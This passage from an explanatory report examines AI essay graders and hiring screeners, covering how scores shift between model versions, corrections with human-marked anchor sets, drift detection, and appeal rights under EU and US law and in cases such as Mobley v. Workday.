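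The condition for lock-in is harder to meet if the AI's trust in each user falls as the number of users grows. Suppose the AI gives all 100 users together the weight of one fully trusted person, so that λ₁ is 0.01. Lock-in would then require λ₂ to be above 1, meaning that people trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to reduce their trust as a group gets larger. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users, both of which would work against lock-in.

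### Evidence from simulations and real chats

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop, with a small OpenAI model playing both 100 people and the authority they consulted. On all four topics they tried, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group ended up near one extreme. But the simulated people may have drifted towards the model's own opinion instead of reinforcing one another's. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2026) found that the results of such simulations often mix real influence with the model's pull towards its default stance and its tendency to agree with whatever statement is in the prompt.

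The evidence from real people comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations on a website that gave access to ChatGPT's models. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. Their main measure covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

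By that measure, diversity fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users, and both trends were statistically significant. When Qiu and colleagues included all concepts, diversity fell in both groups. They suggest that users may have learned to do more varied things with the models, which would work against lock-in.

They also looked for sudden changes in the trend when the website switched to a new version of a model, since the new version might have learned from more recent users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test. Other measures mostly agreed for two of the switches but were ambiguous for the third. When they followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed towards less diversity after new versions, but only two results were statistically significant.

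These results weakly support a feedback loop. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having newer training data, and any of them could change what people talk about. Qiu and colleagues say they are not sure why the drops happened. Their measure tracks which concepts people mention, so two users on opposite sides of the abortion debate could look very similar.

### From advice to scores

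Qiu and colleagues modelled people who ask an AI for advice and believe at least some of the answer, whereas an assessor gives people a mark or a rejection, often without a reason. For the model to apply to scoring, λ₂ would have to represent how much a score changes people's idea of good work, and λ₁ how much the next assessor learns from the work those people then produce. Nobody has measured either for a school or an employer.

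Students who get a mark with comments probably learn something about the grader's standard. A rejected applicant may learn nothing or learn the wrong lesson, as the people who tried to seem analytical perhaps did. People can also write what a grader likes without believing it. That would be enough to spread a style, because training text contains only what people write, but it would do much less to make people's opinions alike.

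The new writing would also have to get into the next assessor's training data. Exam scripts and job applications are mostly private, so a general model is more likely to learn the rewarded style from published sample answers and advice on how to get past AI screeners. The assessor's developers would then have to treat this writing as independent evidence of what is good. Texas has some protection against that, because people score a new set of answers before its scoring engine trains on them.

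Hiring tools that learn from a company's current employees have less protection. If an earlier version of the tool helped choose those employees, its choices shape the new version's examples of success. The people it rejected are missing from those examples, so this feedback loop can continue even if nobody changes their opinions or writing style. Letting a random group of applicants past the screen, as Bana proposed, would weaken the loop if the company added those who did well to the next set of examples.

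## Does replacing the model solve the problem?

A school whose grader is out of date can switch to a newer version. The new version will be trained on more recent facts, but it may mark the same essay differently, so this year's students would face a different standard from last year's. The school could instead pin the grader, which means keeping one fixed version. Pinning keeps the standard the same from year to year, but the grader becomes more out of date.

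A school that rents its grader can keep using the same version only while the provider offers it. Sunkavalli was partway through an audit of essay graders when the provider of Claude Sonnet 4 began refusing requests for it from accounts like Sunkavalli's. The model had already marked all the Brazilian essays, but the audit has no results from it for the American ones. An examination board in the same position would have had to change graders between two exam papers. Open models are safer in this respect because a school can run its own copy for as long as it likes.

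### How far marks move between versions

In Sunkavalli's audit, 12 models from four companies marked 977 Brazilian and 1,400 American essays at least three times each. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting any marks. The audit measures severity against the average human mark for the same essays. On the 1,000-point Brazilian scale, the most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, was 30 points above the human average and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 189 points below it, a spread of 219 points.

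A school would miss this difference if it chose a grader in the usual way, by how well its marks correlate with human marks. All 12 models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures whether two markers agree about which essays are better, and it stays the same if one of them takes 189 points off every essay.

The audit includes five changes of version.

| Old version | New version | Average change in marks |
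|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes are too large to be chance, and they follow no pattern. Claude Sonnet became more lenient and then much harsher. If a school had moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years in which students' work was equally good, the second year's work would have seemed worse by about three-quarters of the standard deviation of human marks. Sunkavalli ran every model through one Amazon service, so part of each change may come from how Amazon ran the model, but students' marks would be affected either way.

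More recent versions also differ. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 score the same machine-learning research proposals. GPT-5.5 scored them 0.73 standard deviations lower.

### Correcting the marks

An institution can correct for severity with an anchor set, a fixed collection of work that people have already marked.

1. Have the new grader mark the anchor set, with the same rubric and prompt that it will use for real students.
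2. Subtract the average human mark from the grader's average mark. For Amazon's Nova Lite, the second-harshest grader in the audit, the result is −148 points.
3. Subtract that result from every mark the grader gives to students. An essay that Nova Lite marks at 480 goes up to 628.
4. Apply the pass mark to the corrected marks.

Sunkavalli tested this with 100 anchor essays and a pass mark of 600. Without the correction, 56% of all essays passed according to the human marks but failed according to Nova Lite. The correction cut this to 10%, but it raised the share that wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of all essays still got the wrong result. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the 12 models should decide on its own who passes.

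Human markers also disagree near a pass mark, but much less than uncorrected models do. In 4% of cases from one set of American essays, one trained rater failed an essay that the other passed. For the uncorrected models, the figure was 11% to 86%.

Most of the gain comes from the first ten anchor essays, which reduced the typical error across the 12 models from 191 points to 167. Using a hundred reduced it only to 160.

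A school doesn't need human marks to check whether a new version's marks have shifted. It can have both versions mark the same 20 essays and test whether the average difference could be due to chance. In Sunkavalli's simulations, this check caught four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. The 19-point change in Claude Opus needed about 100 essays, because an update changes some essays' marks more than others. In the audit, the standard deviation of those individual changes was at least 47 points. With a standard deviation of 47, the average change has a standard error of about 10.5 points over 20 essays, which makes a 19-point shift hard to tell from zero, and 4.7 points over 100. Since the provider may withdraw the old version, the school should store that version's marks for these essays in advance.

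### What a correction cannot repair

A flat correction can't help a student whose essay the grader wrongly ranked below a worse one, or a student who loses marks for informal English. It can also be the wrong size for many students. In two of the four American essay sets, the models graded good essays more harshly than weak ones, so a flat correction would still leave weak essays scored too generously relative to good ones. One set showed the opposite pattern, and one showed neither.

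Severity also depends on the rubric. When Sunkavalli replaced the five-part Brazilian rubric with a single overall mark, individual models' severity changed by up to 0.79 standard deviations. A school therefore needs anchors from its own assignments, marked with its own rubric.

Zhang and Yang distinguish three ways a new version of a model can differ from the old one. It may score work higher or lower by a constant amount, rank the work differently, or no longer tell good work from bad. Anchors can correct only a constant difference. Zhang and Yang found all three changes when they compared old and new versions of open models on several hundred research proposals.

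| Change of version | Average shift, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | Different severity |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 harsher, which could be chance | 39% | Different ranking |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 93% of proposals got the same score |

Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations harsher than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. These changes largely cancelled out in the average, so a funder who checked only the average would have thought Gemma the safest of these updates. The new Mistral version still wrote a specific comment on each proposal, and the defects it listed still separated good proposals from flawed ones, but it gave nearly all of them the same score. It didn't have this problem with computer code, so testing a model on one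 kind of work doesn't show that it is reliable on another.

The changes in the top 30% are partly random, since a model's scores vary even when its version stays the same. Changing the version altered more of the top group than rerunning the same version did, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. This gives a little hope to applicants who are rejected everywhere under this year's model, because next year's will not repeat every decision. But nobody has shown that the people who gain from an update are the ones the old version scored wrongly.

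Zhang and Yang recommend that an institution test a new version on anchors before switching to it. The test takes about 200 scoring requests. If the new version gives most of the work the same score, the institution should not use it. If it passes that check but the ranking has moved by more than it does between two runs of one version, the institution should keep the old version or re-score everyone with the new one. If only the severity has changed, it can correct the marks.

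The test indicated that scores needed correcting after the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The two versions had put 33% of proposals on opposite sides of the threshold, and the correction reduced this to 19%. The anchors understated the shift, giving 0.45 standard deviations instead of 0.73. Zhang and Yang had chosen many of them because they were clearly sound or clearly flawed, and anchors that resemble typical work would probably give a better estimate.

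Model versions may also disagree mainly in one part of the scoring range. *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes how Purdue University scored about 1,200 applicants' statements for a summer research programme. It compares GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 on a scale that went up to 18. On average, the highest and lowest of the three scores differed by about 2 points or less for statements that GPT-5.2 scored at 13 or more, and by at least 4 points for statements that it scored below 10, where GPT-4o tended to be more lenient. Sorting the statements by GPT-5.2's scores probably exaggerates the disagreement over low-scoring statements, because any statement that GPT-5.2 marked unusually low lands in that group.

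Purdue wanted a shortlist of strong candidates, and a staff member reviewed the statements alongside the scores, so disagreement about weak applicants did limited harm. Such disagreement would matter more to an institution that used the scores to eliminate people. The staff had tuned the prompt with about nine statements they had scored themselves, and they had to go back to these examples when the model changed.

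### Telling a changed grader from changed work

If a school's average essay mark falls, the students may be writing worse essays, or the provider may have changed the grader without saying so. To distinguish these, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes mixing anchors, which are texts that humans have already scored, in with the ordinary work. The anchors and their human scores never change, so the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores can change only if the grader does.

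Li's method keeps running tallies of evidence, some for the ordinary work and some for the anchors. An anchor tally starts at 1, and each new anchor multiplies it by

1 + λ(q − g)

Here g is the gap between the grader's score and the human score for that anchor, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average gap before monitoring began is q. The number λ works like the size of a bet and depends only on earlier anchors. If the grader has not changed, g equals q on average, the expected value of the tally stays at 1, and the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. If the grader has become harsher, g keeps falling below q and the tally grows. A second tally with the signs reversed detects a more lenient grader.

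This limit on false alarms holds however often someone checks the tally, unlike the limit in the usual practice. Li simulated a team that ran a standard test at the 5% level after every new anchor score. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulations in which nothing changed.

If the ordinary work sets off an alarm first, the method waits for a set number of further items before attributing the change to the work, in case the anchors set off an alarm too. Li tested this on chatbot answers. In all 60 runs in which Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the method correctly attributed the change to the grader. That was an easy case, because the new grader was more lenient and the alarm for ordinary work responds only to falling scores. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test, and the method attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs and to the work in the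 other ten. In half of those 120 runs, the answers had also become worse. When both change, the method is designed to report only the change in the grader, so a school would have to correct the grader before it could find out whether its students had declined.

The method needs a lot of anchors. The successful runs used 200, with one anchor for every five ordinary items. In another test, with 50 anchors and one for every twenty ordinary items, it wrongly attributed the change to the work in 48 of the 60 runs in which only the grader had changed. The method is also slow, typically taking 370 items to detect the stricter prompt. A teacher with a class of thirty would do better to re-mark all the anchors before each assignment.

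Anchors also preserve the human standard that was in use when they were marked. Li acknowledges that if the standard changes, a disagreement with the anchors no longer shows that the grader is at fault. Suppose examiners marked an answer wrong in 2023 but would accept it now. A grader that accepts it will seem too lenient on the 2023 anchors, and correcting its marks to match them will move the marks back towards the old standard. Unless somebody re-marks the anchors, a school could use the latest model and still enforce an outdated consensus.

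### Unannounced changes and random variation

A teacher who marks with an ordinary chatbot usually can't keep it on one version. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) shows how much a chatbot can change in a month while its product name stays the same. Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days to score the long-term effects of 15 imagined reforms and 40 decisions by American presidents.

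Three of the services changed during the month. Mistral's confidence scores fell by about one point on a five-point scale when the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new interface, and they stayed lower. Claude Opus 5 gave much more neutral scores on five days in the week before its successor came out, then returned to normal. Vasilyev could not find the cause. On six days Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later knowledge cutoff than usual, and on those days it rated the reforms as less effective and less contested. A student whose essay was assessed on one of those days might have got a different mark, and the teacher would have had almost no way of knowing.

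Even an unchanged grader can give the same work different marks, because models choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026), in *Beyond Unit Tests*, had four OpenAI models mark the homework of 23 machine-learning students five times each. GPT-4.1, which can run at a temperature of 0, gave 65% of the students the same total every time, and no student's total varied by more than 1 point. The version of GPT-5 they used, which does not go below 1, gave only 13% the same total every time, and the largest difference was 5 points. A school that switches to a newer model can therefore lose a control it relied on.

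Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, measured the same thing in models from autumn 2026. When one model marked the same project three times, its marks differed by almost 4 percentage points on average. The average gap between the most lenient and the harshest of seven models was 28 points, though six of the seven put the projects in a similar order. Sunkavalli also found that models differ far more in severity than their correlations suggest.

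A school can reduce the random part by averaging several runs. According to Sunkavalli, this makes a mark steadier but no closer to a human grader's, so a student with a harsh AI grader still gets a harsh mark, and gets it more consistently.

### What a pinned grader misses

The main reason to put up with these problems is that newer graders can be much better. *What a difference two years make* (Kortemeyer, 2026) compares three AI systems on one handwritten thermodynamics exam, using the work of 252 students who took it at ETH Zurich in January 2024. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the AI's totals explained by a straight-line fit to the teaching assistants' totals. The last column uses the same line to estimate the AI's total for a student the teaching assistants gave 40 points.

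| System | R² | AI total for a student with 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.46 | 28 |
| 2025 | 0.43 to 0.48 | 21 |
| 2026 | 0.94 | 42 |

The improvement was largest on a question that asked for a diagram, where R² rose from 0.003 to 0.80. A university that had kept using the 2024 system would have marked every year's students consistently, but their marks for diagrams would have been nearly meaningless.

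The improvement may not be due to the model alone. The two earlier systems turned the handwriting and diagrams into text before marking, while the 2026 system, which uses GPT-6 Astra, marked the scanned pages directly and had a revised rubric. It was still lenient by nearly 2 points out of 69.5. The excess was almost the same for weak and strong students, so an anchor set could remove most of it.

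Updates do not always help, however. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked the Brazilian essays about as well as Sonnet 4.5 did, but it agreed less with human markers on a measure that also counts how far apart the marks are, scoring 0.25 compared with 0.36 for Sonnet 4.5.

How much a model update matters to an institution depends on how it uses the scores. An employer who interviews the top 50 applicants each spring can ignore an update that makes the grader uniformly harsher or more lenient, because it affects every applicant in that round equally. An examination board with a fixed pass mark can't ignore it, and neither can a university that compares this year's scores with last year's. Keeping the same model throughout a round and updating it only between rounds, after a test on anchors, avoids the worst problems of both freezing the model and updating it freely.

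### Facts, values or strictness

A new version might give different marks because it was trained on newer facts, its tuned values have changed, or it marks more strictly. Zhang and Yang tested the first explanation by giving the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts for each proposal. If the versions disagreed because one had more facts, the lists should have brought their scores closer together. The gap shrank by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance, and lists of irrelevant facts had at least as much effect. Missing facts therefore don't seem to explain most of the gap. However, the lists were not very informative, because they touched on only about 5% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had found.

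None of these audits chose work whose correct answer had changed between two model versions. Newer knowledge may make little difference for the average essay writer but a large one for a student who cites the 2024 mammogram guideline.

The evidence on values is also indirect. The changes Vasilyev detected mostly affected how strong or cautious the judgments were. Over the month, 95% of the scores for presidential decisions had the same sign as the typical score for that decision. Vasilyev also cites research by Nogueira and colleagues, who put political questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for 36 weeks and found a small drift to the right, often when a new version came out. So values seem to move between versions, but neither study had the models mark anybody's work.

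On this evidence, students are more likely to notice that an updated grader is stricter or ranks essays differently than that it has caught up with a change in accepted opinion. An examination board could measure the two effects separately by adding answers that became correct between the old and new training cutoffs to its anchor set. Suppose the new version marks ordinary answers 12 points lower than the old one did, but the newly correct answers only 2 points lower. The 12-point drop is a change in severity, and the 10-point difference is probably the effect of newer knowledge. If the board then adds 12 points to every mark, ordinary answers get the same marks as before and the newly correct ones get 10 points more.

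## Can appeals and human review correct a shared standard?

Whether everyone is judged by the same standard may matter less than whether anybody has to answer objections to it. Courts in one country apply the same law to everyone, and few people object, partly because the loser can hear the reasons, dispute them and ask a higher court to overrule an old precedent. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need explanations from institutions so that they can stand up for their interests. On this view, a hundred employers could share a screener without wronging anyone if rejected applicants could get a proper answer, and switching to different screeners would not make the process just if nobody could question them.

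This is a plausible view, but it depends on what an appeal can change.

### What an appeal can be about

The medical student wrote that a 42-year-old woman should start having mammograms now. If the marking scheme still contained the 2016 advice, the student could make three different complaints about a failing mark.

- **The score was miscalculated.** The system lost the last page, or added up the marks wrongly.
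- **The rule was misapplied.** Under the 2016 advice, the student should have earned credit for discussing the patient's wishes, but the grader overlooked that paragraph.
- **The standard is out of date.** The 2024 advice has replaced the 2016 advice, so the marking scheme is wrong.

Most appeal procedures allow only complaints that the marks were miscalculated or the marking scheme was misapplied. The reviewer checks the script against the scheme. If the scheme is out of date, even a reviewer who does this perfectly will confirm a failing mark that results from it.

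This limit is reasonable, because if the reviewer accepted the 2024 answer from one student, classmates who wrote the same thing and didn't appeal would still fail. Correcting the standard fairly means changing the scheme and re-marking everyone, which the person who handles individual appeals rarely has the authority to do.

### A second reading by the same model

The cheapest way to handle an appeal is to run the grader again. This helps only with mistakes that the grader makes by chance.

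Suppose a grader has wrongly failed 100 students. Twenty failed because of random variation, and a second run would pass 18 of them. The other 80 wrote in a way that the grader misreads every time, so they would fail again. The second run may also pass some students who deserved to fail, since random variation can raise grades as well as lower them. If the students failed because the marking scheme contains an outdated answer, a second run would pass almost none of them.

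Another company's model would do somewhat better, but the leading models make many of the same mistakes. A human reader might correct the marks of most of the 80 students whose style the grader misreads, but will still fail the student with the newer answer unless allowed to depart from the marking scheme.

### European law in December 2026

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an institution may not normally let a machine alone make a decision that changes somebody's legal position or affects them about as seriously. The rule has exceptions for contracts and explicit consent, but even then the person can obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

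An employer can often avoid the GDPR's limits on automated decisions by having a recruiter make the final choice. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender receiving it draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to a hiring vendor whose label employers nearly always follow, though the case concerned loans.

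The EU's AI Act goes further on paper. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists AI tools for recruitment and selection as high-risk under the Act, and the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include tools that evaluate learning outcomes. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for these tools from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

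The postponement has effects beyond the sixteen-month delay, because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply. According to the regulation's preamble, a vendor may even keep supplying copies of an existing system without additional obligations "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged". A significant change to the design ends the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

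This gives private vendors a reason to keep an old assessor unchanged. A company whose screener was on sale in 2027 could avoid the new obligations by keeping its design, but might incur them if it replaced the model inside. Vendors have commercial reasons to update anyway, and it is not yet clear how large a change counts as significant. Still, the incentive is odd in a law partly meant to stop AI from perpetuating old patterns of discrimination.

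The Act also contains a right to explanation, set out in *Article 86* (European Commission). If an institution decides against someone with the help of a high-risk system, that person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 can cover decisions in which a human took part. AlgoSoc argues that the right matters only where the GDPR does not already give a right to an explanation.

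It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It falls under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, and the postponement does not name it. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the provisions that define those systems have been postponed. Even when it applies, it gives a person an explanation, not a new decision. A student could learn that the grader relied on the 2016 advice and still have no right to a mark under the 2024 advice.

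The Digital Services Act gives social media users two levels of appeal. Platforms, except small ones, must give users at least six months to complain about a removal, free of charge, and may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body, usually for nothing or a small fee, but its decision does not bind the platform. These procedures suit cases where a moderator misapplied a rule, such as by mistaking a satirist's cartoon for abuse. A user who thinks the rule itself is obsolete has a weaker case, because the reviewer will usually start from the platform's own policy. Facebook revised its rule about the origin of COVID-19 because the company changed its mind, not because users won appeals.

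### New York and Colorado

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers who rely heavily on an automated hiring tool to have it independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell applicants about the tool in advance. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. It doesn't cover age or disability, and it can pool data across employers, which can hide large gaps in particular jobs. It also doesn't examine whether the tool's criteria predict good work, so a tool that rewards an obsolete skill, such as Adobe Flash, could pass if it selected people from each group at similar rates.

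The law allows penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but enforcement has been weak. A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, but auditors who checked the same companies found at least 17.

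Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by x.AI could delay it. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs and access to education, and it excludes content moderation.

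An employer that rejects someone with the help of such a tool has 30 days to describe the tool's role in plain language. It must also provide a simple way to request the tool's name, version number and developer, as far as the developer has supplied them. Developers must notify employers of updates likely to affect the tool's output.

These details could be the most useful part of the law, and they would have helped Kyle Behm. A Coloradan rejected by six employers could ask each one which tool and version it used, and find out whether all six had used the same one. Employers can withhold trade secrets, but they must say that they are doing so.

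The law also lets rejected people correct wrong personal data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", have a human review the decision. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to overrule the decision, consider the underlying evidence, and not default to the tool's output. But the duty to correct data excludes "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". An applicant can therefore get a wrong graduation date corrected and ask a person to reconsider the rejection, but cannot demand a different score. The employer does not have to change the criteria for the next applicant.

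Applicants also can't sue under these provisions. Only the attorney general can enforce them, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature set aside $46,190 for enforcement in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little staff, the attorney general will probably pursue a few conspicuous cases and leave most individual complaints alone. Existing discrimination law still applies, and in suits under it, courts must divide fault between the employer and the developer. Neither can use a contract to shift its own liability to the other.

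### Mobley v. Workday

In the United States, a discrimination suit is the main way to challenge a vendor's standard directly. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its software had blocked him from more than 100 jobs. Workday is an unusual defendant because it was not the employer for any of those jobs. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday could be acting as the employers' agent. In May 2025, she preliminarily allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective claim.

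On 22 June 2026, Lin mostly refused to dismiss the plaintiffs' newer claims, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Claims under California law may proceed even for people who neither lived nor applied for jobs in California, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. Lin dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants, on procedural grounds. Workday says the allegations are false and that its tools consider only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

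Lin also allowed a claim to proceed that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. Recruiters disagree about career gaps, so this claim challenges a standard as well as its application. A single applicant can tell one employer that a gap was for cancer treatment, and the employer may make an exception, but the lawsuit concerns whether a vendor may supply a tool that counts such gaps against people at all.

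Thousands of plaintiffs in a suit of this size can ask a court to order the release of scores and look for a pattern, which one rejected applicant can't find in a single result. The suit may also change more than an individual complaint would. An employer that loses to one applicant can interview that applicant and carry on as before, but a vendor that loses may have to change the product for every customer. Defenders of shared algorithms make the same point, that one repair reaches everybody, and here a court can force the repair.

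But discrimination law covers only standards that harm a protected group. Students who give the newer answer about mammograms aren't a protected group, and neither are web developers whom an outdated screener rejects for not knowing Flash.

The case could also fail if the applicants have too little in common. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request to sue as a class and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that two companies built the three disputed features, that each employer enables and configures them, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The plaintiffs' declarations mention 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not, and report the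 same rejection or silence from both groups.

If those figures are right, fewer than one in five of the employers in the declarations had switched on a disputed feature, which would make Workday much less of a monoculture than its size suggests. The similar outcomes are weaker evidence, because most job applications fail wherever people send them, and a list of rejections would look much the same whether or not the software treated older people worse. Telling the difference would require comparing rejection rates by age, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

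### How many people appeal, and how many win

In 2020, YouTube sent human reviewers home during the pandemic and relied more on automated removal. Between April and June it removed about 11.4 million videos. Uploaders appealed about 320,000 of these removals, or 2.8%, and YouTube restored about half of the appealed videos, compared with about 25% in the previous quarter. Relying more on automation apparently led to more mistakes, as the company had warned.

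The success rate of appeals is a poor guide to how often the system was wrong overall. The restored videos were 1.4% of all those removed. The share of removals that were mistakes could be anywhere from 1.4%, if nobody who didn't appeal had a good case, to half, if their cases were as good as those of the people who did. It is probably much nearer 1.4%, because spammers seldom appeal, but appeals alone can't establish that.

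Few disputes reach an outside body. The largest platforms report hundreds of millions of restrictions every six months, but in the first half of 2025 the EU's dispute bodies reviewed only about 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They overturned the platform's decision in about half of the cases they closed. A dispute body can help the person who brings a case, but to have much effect on a moderator's standard, it would need to select cases that reveal a general fault.

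Machine-scored school tests show a similar pattern. Dallas's school district asked Texas to rescore about 4,600 reading tests from spring 2024, and about 44% came back with higher scores. The district chose which tests to send, so that figure doesn't show how many scores across Texas were too low. In England, where people mark GCSE and A-level exams, schools challenge about 5% of grades in a normal year, and about a fifth of those challenges succeed.

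A rescore in Texas costs $50 unless the score goes up. At that price, Dallas's unsuccessful requests would have cost nearly $130,000. A large district can pay staff to find promising cases and can cover the fees when more than half of them fail. A family with one doubtful score has less information for deciding whether to request a rescore. The state now automatically rescores long answers near a performance boundary, which is fairer in this respect because nobody has to request it.

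Hiring has no comparable figures, because most employers offer no appeal. According to experts cited by Claims Journal, there has been little litigation partly because many applicants don't know when an employer has used AI. This probably also explains why there were only two complaints in New York. A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that a hiring tool works well.

### England's grades in 2020 and Massachusetts's essays in 2025

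The best-known revolt against an automated standard was over England's 2020 exam grades. England cancelled its exams because of the pandemic, and Ofqual used a statistical model to produce grades instead. Teachers predicted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. For larger groups, the model did not use the predictions. It took the grades that earlier students at the same school had received over three years, adjusted them for how well the 2020 students had done in previous exams, and assigned them in the order of the teachers' ranking.

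The model thus used a school's past results as the standard for its current students. If nobody at a school had got the top grade in physics for three years, its best physics student was unlikely to get it either, however good they were. Grades in small classes relied more on teachers' predictions, which helped private schools, where small classes are more common.

When students received their A-level grades on 13 August, 39% of the grades were lower than teachers had predicted. A school could appeal if it had submitted the wrong data, if the exam board had made an error or, in limited circumstances, if its earlier students were a poor guide to its current ones. No student could appeal on the grounds that other people's results were the wrong basis for a grade, which was most protesters' objection. After four days of protest, the government and Ofqual abandoned the model and gave each student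 the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's.

Public anger overturned the standard when the appeals procedure could not, because the standard was shared. Hundreds of thousands of students learned on the same morning that the same model had marked them down. If every school had used its own bad formula, there would have been no single decision to reverse. Protest can remove a standard quickly, but a better one may not be ready. The replacement had faults too, and the share of A-levels at grade A or above rose from about 25% in 2019 to 38%.

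In 2025, an automated system scored essays in Massachusetts's standardised tests, and the state sent schools preliminary results over the summer. A teacher in Lowell read some of the essays and noticed that their scores made no sense. The testing contractor investigated and found about 1,400 wrong scores among some 750,000 essays, or roughly 1 in 500. It rescored the affected essays, and the state corrected the results.

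This worked much better than individual appeals would have, because one teacher's objection led to corrections for students whose families had never complained. The objection succeeded because the fault was a malfunction, which anyone with the essays and the rubric could recognise, and because schools saw the results in time to dispute them. If the grader had worked as designed but with an outdated rubric, the teacher would have had nothing so obvious to report.

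### Do human reviewers overrule the machine?

Many of these laws rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. People are quite good at this when a score is plainly miscalculated. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff who handled calls about suspected child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were more likely to go against a recommendation when the score was wrong than when it was right. They evidently used their own information about each family.

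Recruiters seem a less dependable check on a biased standard. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates to interview using simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, people chose White and non-White candidates about equally often. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, people followed them up to about 90% of the time. These were online participants with nothing at stake, and a recruiter who knows the job might resist more, though one with 2,000 applications also has less time.

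The difference between the two studies makes sense, because a wrong score conflicts with the file in front of the reviewer, whereas a skewed standard produces a series of choices that each look reasonable. Looking at one well-qualified candidate doesn't reveal the bias, and a reviewer who checks one rejection at a time is likewise unlikely to notice that a screener marks down everyone with a career gap.

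Overruling an automated assessment more often can make decisions worse. Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner on average, though some of those exceptions may have been justified. So an employer can't judge its human review by how often reviewers reverse the screener's decisions. A reversal rate near zero could mean that the screener is excellent or that the reviewers are approving its decisions without checking them.

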